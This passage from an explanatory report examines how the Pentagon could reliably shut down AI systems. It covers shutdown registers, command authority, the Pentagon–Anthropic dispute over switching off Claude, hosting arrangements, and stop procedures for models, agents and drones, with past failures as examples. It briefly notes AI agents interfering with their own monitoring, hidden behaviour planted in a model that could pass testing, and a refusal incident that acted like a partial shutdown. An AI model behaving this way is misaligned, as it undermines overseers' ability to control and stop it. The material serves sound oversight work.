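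GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations from that second audit, including its call for an inventory roadmap. It closed that one because the Pentagon had drawn up a high-level roadmap, with milestones and completion dates, after the White House budget office asked for a plan to track AI investments. The Pentagon therefore had a plan for an inventory, but the closed recommendation doesn't mean it finished one.

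The recommendation still open is that the Pentagon define what each of its organizations does on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but had not published the directive that would assign these roles when the Pentagon reorganized the office in August 2025. In August 2026, officials told GAO they were still working on both documents and expected to finish by April 2027. Until then, an Army unit and the CDAO could each think the other was responsible for listing a shared system.

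Later audits have not filled the gap. GAO (2023) found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but it did not cover the Pentagon. A more recent GAO review studied how agencies buy AI, examining 13 purchases at four departments, including the Pentagon. It recommended that the departments systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and the Pentagon accepted, but those 13 cases cannot show how much AI the Pentagon has.

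### What a usable register would contain

A shutdown register needs more detail than a budget inventory, which needs little more than each project's name, cost and sponsor. An officer must be able to use the register at any hour to find out whom to call, what will stop and what to do next. The table lists seven fields for such a register and fills them in for the language models in Maven, as far as public information allows.

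| Field | What it should record | Maven's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The official responsible for the system | The CDAO oversees Maven; no named official found |
| Supplier | Every company that builds, connects or hosts it | Palantir, OpenAI and SpaceX (through xAI); host unclear |
| Location | Each network and data center where it runs | Classified networks; data centers unclear |
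| Dependencies | What it needs and what relies on it | Many data feeds; more than 100,000 Maven users |
| Method of stopping | The steps, who can take them and which parts stop | No public record found |
| Fallback | Who or what takes over the task | No public record found |
| Date last tested | The last shutdown test and the version tested | No public record found |

The missing entries may well be in classified Pentagon files. The blanks show only that outsiders, including most members of Congress, cannot check from public information whether Maven meets Luna's request.

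Dependencies will probably take the most work to list, because each system's owner knows what it relies on but not always who relies on it. The fallback entry is the easiest to fill in inaccurately. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and if the Pentagon has retired those, they can't serve as the fallback. Having staff do the work by hand may not be realistic either. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

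Shutdown tests can also become outdated. If the Pentagon practiced shutting down Maven's language models in January 2026, it was using Claude, and the result may be of little use for ChatGPT or Grok. The register should therefore record the model version used in each test and mark the test as expired when the supplier changes the model. A Senate bill from October would make large AI contractors certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate. Owners could confirm their register entries on the same schedule.

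The Pentagon has too many agents to check one by one. If each check took five minutes, checking 100,000 agents would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, and staff would make many more agents in that time. The Pentagon could instead list GenAI.mil once, with a way to stop every agent on it, and give separate entries only to agents that can change records, run programs or send commands outside the portal. The portal would then have to log each agent's permissions automatically. Stanley said in September that the department was still looking at how to map the work its agents do.

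An enemy who obtained the finished register would learn where each system runs, what depends on it and how to stop it, so the Pentagon would have to classify much of it and split it up. But the officer on duty would still need to read the right entry during a cyberattack, which may mean keeping a printed copy in a safe.

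## Who gives the order and who can carry it out

An officer who has the right register entry may still be unable to stop the system, because an off switch involves three separate powers: the authority to order a shutdown, the technical access to perform it, such as an administrator's password or control of the power supply, and the ability to prevent anyone else from performing it. Without the third, an enemy or a company could stop the system during a battle.

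The power to order a model shut down and the power to carry out that order can belong to different people. If the model runs in a company's data center, a general may have the authority to order it off but depend on the company's engineers to do it. Those engineers have no say over military operations. The Pentagon can remove their access by moving the model to its own machines, but then it needs staff who can shut the model down. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over these two powers for most of 2026.

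### Levels of command

By law, the chain of command for combat forces runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, who each run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Below them are unit commanders and the operators who use the equipment. Directive 3000.09 requires deactivation procedures for weapon operators, but neither it nor the governable principle divides the authority to shut down other AI among these levels. The table is therefore an inference from what people at each level can see and control.

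| Who orders the stop | Likely delay | What they could sensibly stop | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | One weapon, vehicle or account | Stopping a system that is working properly |
| Unit commander | Minutes | Everything of one type in the unit | Acting on a garbled report |
| Combatant commander | Minutes to hours | A shared system across a region | Cutting off units that still need it |
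| Secretary of Defense | Hours to days | A product or supplier across the Pentagon | Overlooking what depends on it |
| President | Hours to days | A product or supplier across the government | Giving an order that is far too broad |

No single level of command suits every system. For example, a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers 18 kilometers in the minute that an operator might spend reaching a commander. The operator of a defensive gun therefore has to be able to stop the gun without asking.

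Maven is the opposite case. If 1,000 of its users could each stop it for everyone, and each did so by mistake once in ten years, Maven would go down about 100 times a year, or twice a week. An enemy could also stop it by fooling or hacking just one of those users.

A sensible rule would let operators stop anything that affects only their own task, but require a more senior officer to stop shared systems. Senior officers could reduce the delay by approving the conditions for a shutdown in advance. For example, a combatant commander could order the officer on duty to turn off Maven's vision models as soon as two units report false targets. Restarting a system could require a higher rank than stopping it, except for systems like a ship's defensive gun, where leaving the system off may be the greater danger.

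### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and made a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025.

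Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

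Hegseth thought the law should set the limits on military AI and that suppliers should not add their own. When he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military needs it.

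Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that used it heavily. He also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it.

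The formal designation followed on 3 March. The law that Lin considered defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system through the products in it. Congress passed that law in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalized technology industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label publicly, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

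### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

He later supported this with two incidents. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

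The worry about the phone call is easy to understand, because an officer under attack can't wait for an executive to answer, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as CGTN reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

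But requiring permission for a use doesn't give a company the ability to stop the model. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose without calling, Anthropic might have had a breach-of-contract claim, but nothing in the court record suggests that it could have cut off the officer's access.

Anthropic denied having any such power. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported that the company told the appeals court in April that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. In sworn declarations to the Northern District of California, its executives said that Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. They also said that the model doesn't change by itself. To alter Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new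 model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

The government produced no evidence against this, and by the time Lin ruled, it had stopped defending the claim about mid-operation sabotage. It relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future model before delivering it.

That is a better argument, because testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model will receive in use, so a model that failed only in rare circumstances might pass. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model for its planned uses and decides when to deploy it. The Pentagon had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate, and did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's products had found any tampering. Her answer is convincing about the models already in service but less so about future ones, because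 a successful hidden change would also leave no evidence.

Still, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed from them because the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and a new supplier can lose that trust too.

The government also cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. Lin found no sign of malice. But the incident shows that a supplier can limit a model without switching it off, through its choice of training and safeguards. A refusal in the middle of a task may look to the user much like a partial shutdown, even though nobody ordered one.

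### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Lin, in California, heard the case on the 2010 law, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the case on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation challenged in her court, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than the harm of having judges manage the supply of vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.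 Under the two rulings, Anthropic could not take new defense contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had used the designation because it needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The six-month phase-out weakens the claim of urgency but doesn't disprove it, because the Pentagon could reasonably want to stop adding Claude to new systems immediately while keeping it in old ones until a replacement was ready.

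Lin's final ruling in August went further than her temporary order. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Some of her strongest evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei about a possible contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here." Before the ruling, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

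On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case history. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

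Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

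Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, so the judges did not have to decide that. They disagreed about whether the Pentagon may treat a supplier it distrusts as a potential saboteur. Unless the full court changes the September ruling, the Secretary has wide power to keep such a supplier out, whether or not that supplier could stop a model already running.

### How long it took to remove Claude

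Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's post on 27 February. According to the Northern District of California order, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked access the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access on 3 March, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models by the end of that week.

The Pentagon gave itself much longer. In early March, its chief information officer ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, or by the start of September. Maven had switched suppliers by then, according to Michael. But Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, which suggests that some of that work still used Anthropic after the deadline. It is not publicly clear whether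 the Pentagon finished by October.

Going by those dates, some agencies blocked Claude in less than a day, while replacing it on the Pentagon's classified networks took about seven months. Most of the difference probably comes from how deeply each had built Claude into its work. An agency whose staff use Claude as a separate tool can block it on its network and send them to another chatbot. The Pentagon had Claude inside Maven, and its contractors had built it into their own products. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had to reengineer what they sold to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

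The Pentagon could have phased out Claude in less than seven months, but it was following a schedule and kept using the model in the meantime, so the phase-out did not test a shutdown capability. In a real emergency, users would lose the model first and have to rely on whatever fallback they had until a replacement was ready.

The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. An official who wanted to turn off every Anthropic model would have had to know about both deployments.

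### Where the model runs

Anthropic supplied Claude Gov but could not stop it. Other companies ran the platforms on which the Pentagon used the model, and they might have been able to stop it, because whoever controls the computers can normally stop what runs on them. Control depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

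The table compares three common arrangements. The developer entries in the second and third rows follow from what Anthropic told the courts about Claude Gov. The rest is inference from how such hosting generally works, and particular contracts may differ.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can do | What a separate cloud company can do | What the Pentagon can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Stop or change the model, or close accounts | Stop the computers, if the developer rents them | Block its own users; ask the developer to stop the model |
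| A government cloud that a separate company runs | Withhold new versions | Stop the computers | Stop its own copies; order the company to stop the rest |
| Weights on Pentagon hardware | Withhold new versions | Nothing | Stop every copy it can find |

A developer can keep more control over a model than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

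A developer that hosts its own model can stop it for every customer from one place, which would be useful if the model proved dangerous. The main risk for the Pentagon is that the developer could use the same control during a dispute. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to prevent this. If they rely only on contracts, the Pentagon could sue over a shutdown, but a court couldn't restore the model during a battle.

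Running the model on Pentagon hardware best protects against a supplier's interference, but the Pentagon then has to provide the chips, the engineers and someone on duty at night who knows how to stop the model. Staff may also copy the weights to many sites, and an order to stop the model works only on the copies someone knows about. A government cloud is a compromise. There are fewer places to search for copies, and the Pentagon can hold its own administrator accounts, but the cloud company still controls the buildings and the power.

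For most frontier models, the arrangement closest to both Luna's request and Trump's memorandum would probably let Pentagon staff stop the model themselves and keep the developer from accessing it. This would not help if the danger came from copies outside the Pentagon. That possibility raises the separate question, now before Congress, of whether the government should be able to order developers to shut down their models.

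Allied governments rent American models and fear that Washington could have them switched off in a dispute, much as Michael feared that Anthropic might switch off Claude. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back on such talk. Diplomats can offer assurances, but an ally whose model runs in an American company's data center has no technical way to enforce them. An ally with the weights on its own hardware could keep using the version it has, though it would still depend on an American company for the next one.

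## Stopping each kind of system

An officer with the authority and access to stop an AI system still needs a procedure, which depends on where the system runs and what it controls. Stopping a chatbot may take a few commands typed at a console. If an enemy is jamming a drone, an order may not be able to reach it, so its designers have to decide before takeoff what it will do without one.

### What "immediately" means

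In the Russian version of her remarks, Luna wanted people to be able to disable AI immediately. No system stops in literally no time, and the delay has four parts:

shutdown time = detection time + decision time + transmission time + stopping time

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitoring program notices it. Decision time then runs until someone gives the order to stop. Transmission time is how long the order takes to reach the system, including any phone call to a supplier's engineers. Stopping time is how long the system then takes to reach a safe state.

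A hypothetical example shows why all four matter. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each carry out one action every two seconds. Together they complete 500 actions a second, or 300,000 in ten minutes. The table shows one plausible way to divide those ten minutes.

| Part of the delay | Assumed time | Actions completed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 minutes | 180,000 |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 90,000 |
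| Transmission | 10 seconds | 5,000 |
| Stopping | 50 seconds | 25,000 |
| Total | 10 minutes | 300,000 |

With these numbers, a switch that cut transmission and stopping times to zero would prevent only 30,000 actions. Letting the officer on duty act without asking a superior would prevent 75,000, by cutting the decision from three minutes to 30 seconds. These counts don't measure harm, since reading 300,000 files may matter less than deleting one.

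Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost control of faster software on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Knight neither admitted nor denied them. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second, three times the pace of the imaginary agents. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute the software ran.

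The fault began when a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. On that server, orders meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted completed trades so that it would stop once it had filled an order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest the function, so in 2012 it kept trading after the orders were filled.

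Knight could have detected the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, and the market did not open until 9:30. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

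Knight also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, according to the SEC. Its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They would have done better to disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards. A military unit would face much the same problem if it had to find out why its AI was misbehaving before it was allowed to shut the AI down.

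Neither Knight's software nor the Navy's Fire Scout drone, the Army's JLENS airship or the Patriot missile system used a modern AI model. The three military systems' failures still bear on Luna's request because they involved radio links, batteries, identification codes and people under pressure, all of which a military AI system would depend on. But these older cases may make failures look easier to detect than they would be in an AI system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that engineers can trace why a rule-based system such as Patriot did what it did, while a machine-learning model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data.

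### Models in a data center

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a procedure for stopping a hosted model. Hosted services generally allow three increasingly drastic steps.

The mildest way to stop a model is to block requests at the gateway, the program that passes users' questions to the model. This can take seconds and is easy to undo. The model stays loaded on its servers but receives nothing new through the gateway. Answers already in progress may still finish, and software that reaches the model by another route can keep using it.

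Staff can then withdraw credentials (the passwords, keys and digital tokens that show a user or program is allowed to use the model). This closes the other routes too, if the servers check credentials properly. Some servers check only a token's expiry date, so a program with a one-hour token could keep using the model for up to an hour after someone closes its account. To prevent this, either the servers have to check each token against a list of canceled ones, or staff have to replace the key that makes all the tokens valid, which logs everyone out.

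The last step is to stop the servers, which ends the model's work for every user, including those who had no problem with it. This can fail because cloud software commonly restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, or moves its work to a second data center, to keep the service running when a machine breaks. Staff therefore have to turn off automatic restarts as part of the shutdown, then send a test request by every known route to confirm that nothing responds.

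If a model is giving one unit bad advice, blocking that unit's requests is enough. If an enemy may have tampered with the model, staff should probably go straight to shutting down the servers. Disconnecting the servers from the network but leaving the power on may be better, because it isolates the model while preserving the contents of memory, which investigators will want and a power cut would erase.

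If the software layer between Maven and its language models automatically sends requests to a second model when the first one stops, users may hardly notice the change. This is useful when the first model is faulty, but dangerous when the data is wrong, because the second model will read the same false reports and may reach the same wrong conclusion.

### AI agents

Stopping the model doesn't stop any programs, scheduled jobs or instructions to other software that an agent has already set in motion, so staff have to deal with these separately. Some recent AI agents have interfered with their own monitoring, so a shutdown should not depend on the agent's cooperation. A message telling the agent to stop is a reasonable first attempt, but the controls staff rely on should be on machines and accounts that the agent cannot change.

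Suppose an agent manages fuel for two bases. To move 10,000 gallons, it subtracts the fuel from the first base's records, adds it to the second's, books trucks and sends instructions to the drivers. If staff stop it between the first two steps, the records will be short 10,000 gallons. If they stop it after it books the trucks, the trucks may sit empty, or drivers may arrive at a depot where no one expects them.

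A fuller shutdown therefore has three more steps. Staff revoke the agent's permissions in every system it can reach, so programs it started earlier also lose access. They halt queued jobs, such as a fuel order set to go out at midnight. Then they reverse or complete whatever the agent left unfinished.

Revoking an agent's permissions can hinder the repair. An agent without access to the fuel records can't put the 10,000 gallons back, so the people cleaning up need their own accounts with enough access to do it. They also need a log of what the agent did, stored where the agent couldn't alter it.

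Within a single database, software can often group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The fuel transfer could update its two sets of records this way, but the database could not take back a message that a driver had already read. Staff would have to send a second message and, if the trucks had left, turn them around. Knight had a similar, costly problem when its software stopped, because it still held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

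Reversal can also take far longer than the shutdown. If the 1,000 imaginary agents completed 300,000 actions and staff had to check 1 percent of them by hand, at one minute each, the work would take 50 hours. It usually takes less work to make agents wait for a person's approval before they do anything irreversible. That would slow the agents down, which is a drawback when speed was the reason for using them, but only a small share of their actions would need approval.

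### Vehicles and weapons

The gentlest way to stop AI that steers a vehicle is to disengage it and give a person the controls. A pilot in the cockpit can take over quickly. A remote operator needs a working radio link, and some attack drones may have no operator who could fly them.

Even a trained person may take over badly. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the Army's air defenses. He argued that people who only supervise an automated system are slower to notice a problem and to retake control, and that they lose practice at the task itself. A manual mode is therefore less useful than it appears if the operator hasn't flown by hand for months.

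When the operator is far away, an enemy can jam the link. A radio receiver has to pick out the order to stop from background noise, and a jammer adds enough noise to drown it out. The jammer also tends to be closer to the drone than the operator is, and in open air a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 50 kilometers from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 5 kilometers away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but they cannot guarantee that the order arrives. The operator may not know whether it did, since the drone's reply has to get through as well.

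Transmission time in the formula then has no upper limit. ARI points out that militaries most want autonomy when they expect to lose communications, and that this is also when no person can act as the fail-safe.

A fail-safe timer avoids the problem because it works without an order. The operator's station sends the drone a short signal at regular intervals, perhaps once a second, and each genuine signal resets the onboard timer. If no signal arrives for a set period, the drone carries out a preset behavior. The timer should run on hardware separate from the AI, so a fault in one doesn't freeze the other.

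The right period is hard to choose. A drone flying at 50 meters a second covers 1.5 kilometers in 30 seconds, so a long period lets it travel far out of control. If the period is short, any hill that blocks the signal could end the mission, and an enemy could send a whole fleet home with a jammer. Designers can reduce this problem by having the drone respond in stages. It might stop selecting targets after five seconds without a signal but turn back only after a minute. A weapon meant to work without any link can instead start its timer at launch, which limits how long it operates but doesn't let anyone stop it sooner.

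The preset behavior also has to suit the vehicle and where it operates. The table lists common options, with reasons inferred from how such vehicles work.

| Preset behavior | Where it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | During a short loss of signal | The vehicle runs low on fuel or becomes an easy target |
| Return to base | On a clear route with working navigation | False position data sends it somewhere else |
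| Land at once | For a small drone over open ground | The enemy captures it |
| Stop engaging targets but keep flying | Where a crash could hurt people | Nobody controls where it goes |
| Continue the mission | For a weapon with tight limits on time and area | Nobody can stop it if the situation changes |
| Self-destruct | For a munition far from friendly forces and civilians | Debris causes harm, and a false alarm costs the weapon |

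The Navy programmed its Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter with a maximum weight of over 3,000 pounds, to return to base if it lost contact with its operators. On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing one from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, and the helicopter veered northwest instead of returning, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes a Navy captain, Tim Dunigan, who said it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Another spokesman said the return program "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

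The operators recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station. The Navy blamed a software fault, restricted the aircraft's flights and wrote a fix, while The Register reported that something a user did had also contributed. Both the link and the program meant to deal with a lost link had failed. Switching stations might not have helped against a jammer, because a jammer drowns out signals at the aircraft, wherever they come from.

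### When the vehicle has to come down

If neither manual control nor the preset behavior works, a flight termination system can end the flight. It typically has its own receiver and battery, separate from the normal flight controls, and cuts the engine, opens a parachute or destroys the vehicle. Test ranges use these systems to keep stray missiles from leaving the range. They add weight and cost. The vehicle or its wreckage also still falls to the ground, so triggering one over a town could do more harm than letting the aircraft fly on to open country.

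Without such a system, someone may have to bring the vehicle down by force. The Air Force did this to one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Bringing a vehicle down this way is slow if no other aircraft is nearby.

The Army's JLENS was a radar system carried by two unmanned airships tethered to the ground. The Army was testing whether it could spot cruise missiles heading for the Washington area. One airship broke loose from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland at about noon on 28 October 2015 and came down in Pennsylvania around 4 p.m. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that defends North American airspace, gave those times in its statement *Recovery Operations for JLENS Aerostat* (2015).

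The airship trailed 6,700 feet of cable, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Blimp Crashes* (2015), and the cable brought down power lines. The accident injured nobody. WHYY's *Rogue military blimp ‘grounded itself’ after drifting over Pa* reports about 18,000 power outages, whereas Dillow (2016), in *The Pentagon’s Rampaging Surveillance Blimp Will Fly Again*, put the number at some 30,000 homes after the military had finished its review. Two armed F-16s followed the airship, but a military spokesman told reporters that the military never intended to shoot it down.

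Nobody should have needed to consider it, because JLENS had a device designed to deflate the airship automatically if the cable broke. The device failed because nobody had installed its batteries, according to Michael Kucharek, a US Northern Command spokesman quoted in *Pentagon supports restarting tests involving runaway blimp* (Burns, 2016). Kucharek stressed that the missing batteries had not caused the breakaway. Dillow traced the breakaway to a faulty pressure sensor and gusts of nearly 70 miles an hour, which turned the airship side-on to the wind and overstrained the cable. If the device had worked, he wrote, the airship would have come down within a couple of miles, but it dragged its cable for 160 miles.

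The U.S. Army's *Accident Investigation Report* (2017) records that emergency blowers came on just before the cable broke, powered by three other battery units meant for a loss of electricity on board. The last pictures of the airship show the blowers still running. Blowers normally keep such an airship inflated, so the backup that helped hold it in the air had power when the one that should have brought it down did not. People tend to notice quickly when the equipment that keeps a system running fails, but they may not notice for months that a shutdown device doesn't work, because nobody has needed it.

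### Making sure the order is genuine

Every remote stop command is also a weakness, because an enemy who could fake one convincingly could stop the vehicle without shooting it down. The vehicle must therefore check who sent the order before it obeys.

A common method relies on a secret key, a long random number stored both at the operator's station and in the vehicle. The station uses the key and the text of the order to calculate a short code, then sends the order and code together. The vehicle repeats the calculation and carries out the order only if the codes match. An enemy without the key would have to guess the code. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so guessing it at a million tries a second would take almost 300,000 years on average.

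The enemy could instead record a genuine order and broadcast it again the next day. To prevent this, the station numbers its orders and includes the number in the calculation. A vehicle that has already accepted order 58 will reject any later copy of it.

If 1,000 drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone may be able to stop the other 999. Giving each drone its own key prevents this but requires a separate message to each one. At ten messages a second, stopping the whole group would take 100 seconds. Digital signatures avoid both problems because every drone can store the same public key, which can check orders but can't create them. Signed messages are longer, though, which makes them somewhat harder to get through jamming.

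None of these methods protects the fail-safe timer, because an enemy can jam a link without a key. If a drone is set to fly home when it loses its link, jamming will send it home. Authentication prevents forged orders, but designers still have to choose a preset behavior that helps the enemy as little as possible.

Strict checks can also reject the right people. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the identification system failed. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a radio challenge with a code to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's encrypted reply was not working, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The aircraft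 could also have identified itself with a simpler, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The same could happen to a shutdown order. A drone with last week's key would reject a genuine command as a forgery and keep flying, and its operator might learn of the mismatch only in an emergency. After the accident, the commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure. He also recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification check with a controller after takeoff. A drone could similarly exchange a harmless authenticated test message soon after launch, while it is still close enough to recover easily.

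### A minute to decide

Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defense system, has two firing modes, and the difference between them matters most when time is short. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British investigators. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so their figure is probably better. The crew's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.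 The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

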